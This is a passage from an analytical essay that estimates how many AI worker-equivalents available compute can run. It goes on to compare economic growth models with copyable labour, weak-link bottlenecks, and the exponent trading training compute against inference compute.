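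That comes to 25 gigabytes per copy. With the dimensions Dean gives for the model, full working memory at four bits per number would take about 250 gigabytes, so his count depends on roughly tenfold compression. Compression on that scale is plausible. Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with a trillion weights, compresses its working memory and, by Sevilla's figures, needs about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, compared with 42 gigabytes for the older and much smaller Llama-3-70B.

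A copy that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. Sevilla models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 for users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users, because the chips are then computing as fast as they can. The rack's memory has room for about 46,000 users, each with their own copy. Since the rack generates roughly 400,000 tokens a second in practice, each of those copies would produce about nine tokens a second, which is close to the speed of human thought but very slow for a software agent.

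Longer inputs sharply reduce the number of copies that can run at once. Sevilla estimated how many tokens a second all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if each user got at least 35 tokens a second. With 8,000 tokens of input, the estimate was 20 billion tokens a second, enough for at most 570 million users at once. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to what an agent on a long task needs, it was 500 million tokens a second, enough for at most 14 million users.

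The largest recent count comes from Li and Bye, who use memory differently. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip, limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye converted projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300 chips. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents with frontier models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. Stewart (2026) describes this figure as the upper bound in *The Epoch Brief*.

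These counts are for hardware used entirely to run agents. Some of the chips will train models or run experiments, and others will sit idle until they have a building or a power connection. If 20% of the capacity ran agents, the frontier count would fall to between 7 and 34 million.

### Comparing counts at different speeds

Dean expects the leading AI company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. His more detailed table for the last quarter of that year lists fewer copies, 600,000, running at 430 tokens a second. Together they would write 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than the 19 trillion Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025, although 600,000 is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's 7 million workers. The copies in Dean's scenario are also far more capable than GPT-5, so the same amount of text would be worth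 more.

| Method | Chips | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Those that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 | Copies at ten tokens a second |
| Brain computation | OpenAI's for running models, 2025 | About 100,000 | Brains that never sleep |
| Tokens, thinking speed | OpenAI's for running models, 2025 | 80 million | Worker-equivalents |
| Tokens, METR tasks | OpenAI's for running models, 2025 | 2.4–24 million | Worker-equivalents |
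| Memory, frontier models | World shipments, 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | Simultaneous agents |
| Memory, efficient open-weight model | World shipments, 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion | Simultaneous agents |
| Dean's scenario | 6% of the leading company's, late 2027 | 600,000 | Copies at 430 tokens a second |

An operator can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones, but the fast ones produce less in total. On Dean's 1,000 imagined chips, 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second each, for a total of about 20 million tokens a second. If the operator instead spreads each model over ten chips and serves only ten copies from it, 1,000 copies run at 1,350 tokens a second each, for a total of 1.35 million. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls by more than nine-tenths because far fewer copies share each reading of the weights.

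Running fewer, faster copies makes sense when each step of a job depends on the one before. A hundred slow copies can sort 100 piles of documents, but they can't finish a long proof sooner if the second half can't be started until the first is done. A forecast should therefore give both the number of copies and their speed.

### How the count grows

The world's workforce is about 3.5 billion people, which is 500 times the starting count of 7 million copies. If the count multiplies by *g* each year, it reaches 3.5 billion after ln 500 / ln *g* years. If compute triples every year and nothing else changes, this takes about 5.7 years.

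Tripling is close to the recent trend. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match.

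Growth in raw arithmetic may understate growth in the capacity to run agents, though, because agents depend heavily on memory. Li's index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* also includes memory and the links between chips. It shows that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

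| What changes each year | Growth in worker-equivalents | Years from 7 million to 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.8 |
| Compute triples | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| Capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.1 |
| Compute triples and software halves the computation per task | 6-fold | 3.5 |
| Compute triples but the computation per task doubles | 1.5-fold | 15.3 |

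The last two rows show how much the number of worker-equivalents depends on the computation per task. Better software lowers that computation, but harder tasks and longer thinking raise it, as in Ord's argument. If the computation per task tripled every year, the number of worker-equivalents would not grow.

Using chips more fully gives a one-time gain. Raising their use from 12% of peak arithmetic to 30% would multiply the count by 2.5 and bring the date forward by about ten months. A shortage of customers would have a longer-lasting effect, because companies would also buy fewer chips. Li and Bye think a glut of agents is possible. In May 2026, Sevilla found signs of the opposite, with demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them growing 3.4-fold.

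The starting number of workers is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. If the number triples every year, it takes 2.2 years to reach 3.5 billion from 300 million, but 8.3 years from 400,000.

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. Multiplying OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents by 500 gives 550 million. At the $15,000 and 550 watts that Dean projects for each one in 2027, they would cost about $8 trillion and draw 300 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the generating capacity he gives for the United States. Chips will keep improving after 2027, so the actual cost might be much smaller, but somebody would still have to build the factories and power stations. One company can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. In Dean's projection, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year while the world's grows 2.25-fold. The difference comes entirely from the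 company's rising share, which cannot exceed 100%.

### Why a copy is not a worker

Li and Bye convert agents into full-time employees using only hours worked. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so 33 to 171 million agents work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They note that agents can also work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. An estimate of worker-equivalents has to account for both.

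The same model works faster on some tasks than on others. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) roughly estimates that the world could run 6.8 million digital employees, and suggests that they might write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. In ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times, they would be no faster than people. In one test of such work, the best agent completed 72.7% of tasks, compared with 72.4% for humans, but agents typically need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

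Small failure rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes a 20-step task correctly only 54% of the time. If errors were independent between attempts and there were a reliable way to recognise a correct result, three attempts would raise the chance of success to 90%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second and third attempts usually add less than that.

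An employee also knows things about the workplace that aren't in any manual. A new copy has only its weights and whatever text its user supplies, and Dean's 20,000 tokens hold only about 15,000 words. Giving each copy a longer record of the job makes it more useful but uses memory that could have run other copies. A forecaster therefore can't combine a number of copies that assumes short texts with abilities measured on a test that allowed long ones.

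No number of copies can make up for a skill the model lacks. Worker-equivalents measure only the tasks the AI can perform, so 7 million of them can't fill 7 million jobs if each job includes something the model gets wrong. Epoch AI acknowledges this, but also suggests that the gaps could close quickly if millions of copies pooled what they learned from their work. For now, a copy that can do nine-tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, and estimating how much that limits output requires a growth model.

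People also have to check the work. Suppose 1,000 copies run around the clock at five times human speed. They attempt as much work as 21,000 full-time employees, and if 60% of the results are usable, their usable output equals that of 12,600. If checking an hour's worth of human work takes six minutes, the employer needs 2,100 checkers. With only 100, it can accept the work of 600 employees. 48 copies could supply that much, so the other 952 add nothing. Checking one task in ten would let the same 100 people cover ten times as much work, but most of the faulty results would go undetected.

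## Estimating growth when workers can be copied

To turn a number of worker-equivalents into a growth forecast, a forecaster has to decide how labour combines with the other things that production needs. Economists express this as a production function, a formula for the output that each combination of inputs yields. A common choice is

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>0.7</sup> × *K*<sup>0.3</sup>

where *Y* is yearly output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that workers and owners of capital receive. Doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

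### Growth with a fixed workforce

In an ordinary economy, people can use part of their output to build more capital, but not more workers. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23%, since 2<sup>0.3</sup> is 1.23. Suppose an economy has capital worth 2.5 years of output, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Capital then grows by 3% a year and output per person by 0.9%. As capital grows, more of the investment goes into replacing what wears out. Once capital is worth four years of output, replacement uses all the investment and growth stops. From then on, output per person rises only if technology improves.

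Copied workers change this because people can invest output in hardware that runs more workers. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. When labour and capital are both accumulable, each new worker can have as much equipment as the last, so the return on investment stays the same however large the economy becomes.

### Growth from reinvestment

Suppose that each worker-equivalent needs hardware costing *c* and other capital costing *k*, such as a workshop or a vehicle. Each year it produces output worth *y*, after its owner has paid for electricity, repairs and human checking. If there are *N* worker-equivalents and their owners reinvest a share *s* of this output, they spend *syN* a year. That buys *syN*/(*c* + *k*) more worker-equivalents, complete with equipment. Meanwhile a fraction δ of the stock wears out. Dividing by *N* gives the growth rate:

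*g* = *sy*/(*c* + *k*) − δ

Erdil and Besiroglu provide figures for this calculation from the US economy in 2019, which had output of about $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. In their model, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI hardware and 30% into other capital. The table uses this split for three hardware costs, with 20% of output reinvested and technology unchanged. The last column is based on the assumption that hardware lasts four years and other capital lasts 20 years, so about 19% of the combined stock wears out each year.

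| Hardware per worker-equivalent | Other capital | Output a year | Growth before wear | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $6,400 | $32,000 | 30% | 11% |
| $150,000 | $64,000 | $65,000 | 6% | −13% |
| $1.5 million | $640,000 | $129,000 | 1.2% | −18% |

The cheap case uses Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the cost of matching a human brain's computation, which is a little low. Their assumption of a $30,000 chip running at 40% of its peak implies a cost of about $19,000, which lowers growth before wear to 26%. They left wear out of the main calculation, but they note that even if 30% of the stock wore out each year, reinvesting 40% of output would bring growth to the 30% threshold.

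A copy would cost $150,000 if matching a brain took ten times as much computation, and they think explosive growth is unlikely at that price. The estimate would fit a copy that has to think at great length about everything it does. Robot bodies could also make explosive growth less likely, since an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

Where the rate is negative, a fifth of output wouldn't be enough to keep replacing the hardware. Investors would at some point stop adding copies and people would go on doing much of the work, so a negative rate doesn't mean that the economy would shrink. On these assumptions, copying alone can sustain growth only if hardware costs less than about $29,000 per worker-equivalent.

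Even the $150,000 copy would be worth buying at first. The average US worker has about $390,000 of capital, and under the production function, one more worker adds about $78,000 of output a year, so the copy would pay for itself in about two years. But as more copies shared the same buildings and equipment, each would add less, and the economy would get a one-off rise in output instead of lasting growth. Cheaper hardware could change that later. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which would cut the price of a copy from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years.

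Forecasters sometimes multiply the number of copies by today's output per worker. In the cheap case, that credits each copy with $111,000 a year instead of $32,000, because it assumes each copy has $390,000 of equipment that nobody has paid for. A sign of this mistake is that forecast output rises in proportion to the number of copies while no other input increases.

The formula can also check claims of faster growth. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* repeats an earlier argument that an economy able to copy people could double every year or even every month. Even if nothing wore out, doubling every month while reinvesting 20% of output would require copies to earn back the cost of their hardware and equipment in about nine days, rather than the eight months it takes in the cheap case.

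### Copies that multiply until wages fall

The economist Robin Hanson wrote about copied labour in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. He assumed that nobody had yet worked out how to write human-level AI from scratch, so human skill was still in demand. An upload can be copied as a trained adult, ready to work.

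His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She compares the wage a copy could earn with the cost of its computer brain and body. If the wage is high enough, the copy can start life owing that cost, repay it and still find its life worth living. An upload who accepts this reasoning keeps making copies until the wage falls to the lowest she would work for. A few such uploads can set the wage for the whole profession, and many other lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen.

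Hanson expected the minimum to fall over time, because the uploads willing to work for the least would multiply the most. It could fall no further than subsistence, the cost of keeping a copy running and productive. Until it reached that level, the population would grow as fast as factories could build hardware, copies could get loans and the economy could absorb new workers. The essay gives no growth rate.

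In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the resulting wage as the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job. Training is a fixed cost, so with enough copies the wage comes close to the cost of renting and running the hardware.

Hanson later estimated growth rates in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He chose cautious assumptions, including diminishing returns, with a doubling of every input raising output by only about 70%. He assumed that the human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, while computers are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do all human jobs at a competitive cost,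 it grows 45% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every 18 months. If people keep jobs worth 5% of output for themselves, the doubling time is 27 months.

Hanson ignores wear and lets owners build and use new hardware instantly, and both simplifications raise these figures. The growth also depends almost entirely on falling computer prices. Putting other rates into his equation gives 25% a year if prices halve every four years, but 4.3%, no faster than before, if they stop falling, because he assumes diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant returns, so they get rapid growth even with constant hardware prices.

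In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Total output can still rise because the number of machine workers grows even faster than output. Income per human can also rise if people own the machines or other capital.

Hanson also considered machines taking over one type of job after another. If people's advantage over computers differed by a factor of three between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jobs, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in about four years. This assumes output per human grows 22% a year over that time.

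Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reach a similar view of population. Their paper is mainly about the moral claims of conscious machines and gives no production function or growth rate. They assume people can build hardware quickly as long as its output covers the manufacturing cost. The number of digital minds could then grow exponentially or faster until something else ran short. Owners could also delete an old mind and replace it at once with a copy of the newest version, whereas a human child takes years to become a worker. If people kept making digital minds until wages barely covered the cost of another one, scarce natural resources would push wages towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a person to live on.

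Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on AI models choosing whether to be copied, which current models don't do. Competition between owners who run the same model would push the price of its work down to the cost of running it, unless one of them could limit the supply.

### The 2023 case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu add a second argument, based on better technology. Copied workers can do both ordinary jobs and research, and economists have measured how quickly research gets harder. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research spending eventually makes technology only about 25% better. Suppose the economy doubles both its physical inputs and its research. If the physical inputs alone raise output by 60%, the better technology brings output to 1.6 × 1.25, or 2, times its original level. If either return is higher, output more than doubles. The larger output then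 pays for more inputs and more research, so growth keeps accelerating.

Something similar may have happened over much of history, when more output supported more people, who had more ideas. That feedback loop ended when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Copied workers would restore it, since owners can turn more output into more workers. The argument holds only if AI can do nearly all research and production, and if people can increase the physical inputs. If land or power stays fixed and matters enough, doubling everything else may raise output by less than 60%.

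Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and conclude that if we develop AI that can do most or all human tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They put the chance that regulation prevents it at between 10% and 33%, and compare such regulation to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but didn't stop it. These probabilities are judgements, because no economy has ever had copied workers and the models have to be extrapolated well beyond the data that supports them.

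Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model that lets users test many of these assumptions together. It replaces the fixed cost of a worker-equivalent with a chain of steps. Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better software. The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount used to run models determines how much labour AI supplies for each task. The resulting output pays for the next round of investment.

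The model also calculates the share of output invested instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner chooses the share that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. The model includes the cost of expanding capital quickly, limits on energy and on the heat from computation, and a fixed input such as land. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computation full automation requires, which tends to reduce investment.

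*GATE* is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting a year. It leaves out the supply of training data, new kinds of tasks and technological progress outside AI. Its planner also knows the future unless the optional uncertainty is turned on, so investment may come earlier than it would from companies that have to guess.

### When the remaining tasks hold output back

The main reply to these forecasts is that tasks AI can't do could limit growth. Hanson's model of job types has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below one, more of one kind can't always make up for the shortage, and the scarcest kind of work limits output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They found that growth could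 stay limited even when machines did almost everything, though it could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". Suppose that AI can do tasks that now account for 95% of costs, and people have to do the other 5%. Set all quantities to 1 at the start, let *X* be the new supply of work on the automated tasks and write σ for the elasticity. With the human tasks unchanged, output is

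*Y* = [0.95*X*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + 0.05]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The exponent on *X* is then about −2.33, so when *X* is a million, the first term is almost zero. Output is 0.05<sup>−0.43</sup>, or 3.6 times its original level.

| Supply of work on automated tasks | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
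| 10 times | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 8.3 times |
| 1 million times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 970 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, increasing the supply of copied labour tenfold brings nearly the whole gain, and increasing it another 100,000-fold adds almost nothing. A forecaster using such an elasticity should therefore spend less effort counting copies and more finding out which tasks they can't do. If copies could do all but 1% of tasks, output would rise 7-fold, and if they could do all but 0.1%, it would rise 19-fold.

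In the example, displaced workers also stay out of the remaining tasks. If everyone who did the automated 95% could move into the last 5%, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu assume such movement when they estimate that automating 90% of tasks could raise output 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Without it, their formula gives a tenfold rise. *GATE* lets users choose between full movement and none. Actual movement would probably be partial, since many people could train as electricians or carers within a few years, but retraining can't create more land or give one trusted negotiator more hours.

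The speed of takeoff depends on how long the gain takes as well as how large it is. A 3.6-fold rise in output over 30 years adds about 4.4% a year, but the same rise in less than five years would meet the definition of explosive growth.

### Evidence for weak links

Estimates of the elasticity vary a lot. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that suggests a value of 0.3 between capital and labour, and individual studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks is lower still, because firms can switch some tasks from people to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on another review, which found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the example, the rise is 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 970-fold at 0.7.

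Computers are the closest precedent for a million-fold increase in an input. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. If computers could easily replace other inputs, falling prices should have led firms to spend a growing share of income on them.

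The same figures show that computers kept taking on new tasks. With a fixed set of tasks and an elasticity of 0.3, their share would have fallen almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the growth in US private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Most of the gain came from giving machines more kinds of work rather than making them better at the same work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do extremely fast, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

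Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. Workers in this model can move to the remaining tasks, but growth still accelerates slowly because automation continues at a pace based on the past. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that case becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. (An infinite result means that the model has stopped being a description of a real economy.)

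These results depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. They also labelled the March 2026 version of their paper preliminary.

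In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, apparently from a revised version, but expects at least 30%. The blogger thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Both sides agree that the last tasks matter most, and they disagree mainly about when those tasks will be automated. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating a steady 1% of tasks each year gives slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

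### Physical limits, delays and demand

Physical limits are more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output needed as much land and energy per dollar as it does now, it could grow roughly 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. This is an outer limit, though, and a shortage of power stations can hold growth back long before output reaches it.

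Building takes time, and firms can't raise investment immediately. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, investment moves gradually towards the amount that people have saved for it. If growth would be 30% a year without delays, their equation gives 27% when investment closes half the gap in three months, 23% when that takes a year, and 15% when it takes five years. They call the effect of delays minor, which is fair for delays of months but not of years. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in single years, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be twice the highest rate they found in its catch-up.

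Demand is harder to judge. In the past, a larger workforce also meant more people to feed, house and entertain. Copies add workers without adding human customers, so for demand to keep up, the same people would have to consume more or better things. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is plenty of room for this, because raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by several orders of magnitude. With enough resources, this would require no new technology.

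People may also insist on human teachers, therapists or athletes even when AI could do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if such services made up a quarter of the economy and the elasticity were one-third, output could still rise eightfold. This estimate again depends on displaced workers moving into those services. If the workers don't move, the formula gives only a doubling.

### Growth and investment so far

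World output has never grown by close to 30% in a year, and long-run US figures show no sign of a takeoff. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same half-century, US growth stayed at about 2% a year. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario already starts at 4.2%, so the economy as a whole has not behaved like the computer industry.

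This is weaker evidence against a future takeoff than it may seem, because most of those computers could not take over a worker's job. A small input can also grow very fast without much effect on the whole economy. If AI accounted for 0.5% of the economy's costs and the amount of AI tripled in a year, that would add only about one percentage point to growth, even if AI did not become less valuable as it became plentiful.

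Investment is changing much faster, with the world's AI computing capacity more than tripling each year. Investors paid for much of Anthropic's expansion in 2025, when its compute cost more than it earned in revenue, but in the first half of 2026 its revenue was well above its compute costs. Reinvestment has to come from this surplus, which must also cover staff and other costs. Even doubling the half-year revenue to estimate a full year gives less than 0.2% of US output in 2019.

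Spending on data centres adds to measured output as soon as construction begins, even if the copies that later run there produce nothing useful. Faster growth during a building boom would therefore be poor evidence that copied labour is accumulating. A better indicator is the share of total income that pays for computing. If copies can replace workers across most tasks, that share should rise for years even as computation gets cheaper. Weak links would make it fall again, as it did after 2000. A rise over a year or two could come from a chip shortage, which makes buyers pay more without making the copies more capable.

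## Testing for increasing returns to compute

So far, each added worker-equivalent has produced as much as the last, given the same equipment. But chips can also train a better model, which raises the output of every copy. In March 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu argued in an article for Epoch AI that this gives an AI workforce increasing returns to scale. Romer's replication argument shows that returns increase but not by how much. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the size of the increase from a single measurable number.

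### Output from training and running

Let *T* be training compute, *I* inference compute and *f*(*T*, *I*) the useful work that results. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that running twice as many copies of the same model does twice the work, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I* for some function *g*. They also assume that a developer can swap training compute for inference compute and get the same output:

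*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*<sup>*c*</sup>)

A tenfold rise in training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same work by a factor of 10<sup>*c*</sup>. If we set *x* equal to *T*, the right-hand side becomes *f*(1, *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>), which equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup> by the first assumption. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>.

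Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>. If *c* is 1, output quadruples, because the developer runs twice as many copies and each does twice as much work per unit of computation. "Train once, deploy many" refers to this gain beyond doubling.

### Ways to swap training for running

Developers can make the swap in several ways. Epoch AI's 2023 survey, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how large a swap some of these methods allow. The table gives the largest swap it found for each, as a power of ten, so 2 means a hundredfold. The last column divides the inference figure by the training figure.

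| Technique | What happens | Training | Inference | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | A smaller model learns from more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | The developer removes unimportant weights and retrains | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger one's outputs | Not estimated | Not estimated | – |
| Search | The program looks ahead before each move | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
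| Repeated sampling, costly checks | The model makes many attempts and submits a few | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | The model makes many attempts and tests them all | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Chain of thought | The model writes out its reasoning before answering | Not estimated | Not estimated | – |

Longer training, pruning and distillation use extra training compute to make running cheaper. Search, repeated sampling and chains of thought do the reverse.

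The estimate of *c* depends on which kind of compute a developer is trying to save. As a rule of thumb, the survey found that cutting either training or running compute by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. *c* is therefore below 1 when a developer adds training to save on running the model, and above 1 when a developer cuts training and runs the model for longer. Erdil and Besiroglu's value of about 1, which they call substantially uncertain, lies between the two.

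Returns to compute can increase only if the developer is adding training. If a model already answers in one attempt, more training can't reduce the number of attempts, so the 0.6 for longer training is a better guide than the 2 for repeated sampling. Models that think at length before answering use more compute that training could save, so the higher values may apply to them.

### Evidence on the exponent

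*GATE* and Ord's essay for Forethought both use values between 1 and 2. They provide little independent confirmation, because both rely on the 2023 survey.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on public test results. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much reached with 111,300. The paper reports a *c* of 1.4, but the two token counts give only about 1.2. Each token also takes more computation on a larger model. If the models trained with ten times as much compute had about three times as many weights, as the usual rule of thumb implies, the saving in computation would be only about fivefold, for a *c* of 0.7. The training figures for many of these models are also estimates.

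The exchange rate also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares OpenAI's published charts and finds that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improved results about as much as 100 times as much inference, which gives a *c* of 0.5. For pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, Ord puts *c* at about 1.5, again citing the 2023 survey.

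Ord also explains why reinforcement learning at first seemed to achieve so much with so little compute. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training, yet it cut the tokens needed for a given result to a third. Measured against all training compute, *c* was about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and *c* drops to about 0.6. An exponent fitted to the early period would therefore have overstated later returns.

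Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from only a few points on charts that mostly lack numbers. In one comparison, a better reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one. If a better method also doubled the slope of OpenAI's training, *c* would be about 1. But that comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did, so it mainly shows that *c* is not fixed at 0.5.

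There may be no single exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and training makes that power larger. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, reaching 1% takes 10,000 attempts. If it is inversely proportional to the number of attempts itself, reaching 1% takes 100. The power stops rising once only the inherent difficulty of the tasks is left, so Levi's rule is to train until then and use compute for more attempts afterwards. The analysis assumes a perfect checker, and the evidence from real data is small-scale.

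How much a model gains from longer thinking also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one from longer thinking on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools in conversation.

Companies' spending offers another check. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer minimises its compute bill by spending a share *c*/(1 + *c*) on training. That is a third if *c* is 0.5, half if it is 1 and two-thirds if it is 2. If the anonymous compilation is right that Anthropic spent 56% of its 2025 compute bill on training, *c* would be about 1.3. But companies also train models for customers they don't have yet, and their training budgets may include failed experiments.

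Taken together, the evidence fits anything from about 0.5 to 1.5. I would not read more precision into "near 1" than that.

### A toy economy that makes its own chips

Erdil and Besiroglu show what the formula could lead to with an imaginary economy in which AI workers make the chips they run on. Let *K* be the stock of chips. A fraction *q* of them trains models and the rest makes more chips. Nothing wears out, and the economy reinvests all its output:

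d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*)*KT*<sup>*c*</sup>

d*T*/d*t* = *qK*

Their example has *q* = 1/2, *c* = 1 and *K* = *T* = 1 at the start, and it has an exact solution. Dividing the first equation by the second gives d*K*/d*T* = *T*, so *K* = (*T*² + 1)/2. Putting this into the second equation gives d*T*/d*t* = (*T*² + 1)/4, and therefore

*T* = tan(π/4 + *t*/4)

The tangent becomes infinite at *t* = π, about 3.14. The last column below shows an economy that never trains and uses every chip to make more chips.

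| Time | Training compute, *T* | Chips, *K* | Chips without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 28 | 399 | 20 |

An economy that trains its model produces less at first than one that doesn't, and it doesn't catch up until *t* is about 2.2. After that, its lead grows quickly. Without training, each chip makes new chips at a constant rate, so the stock grows exponentially. With training, a larger stock also improves the model faster, and the better model speeds up every chip, old and new. The first doubling of the stock then takes 1.05 units of time, and the next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30.

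In the actual solution, once *T* and *K* are both large, *K* grows with the square of *T*, so each doubling of the stock makes growth about 1.4 times faster. Epoch AI's article overstates this acceleration when it explains informally that *T* doubles whenever *K* does.

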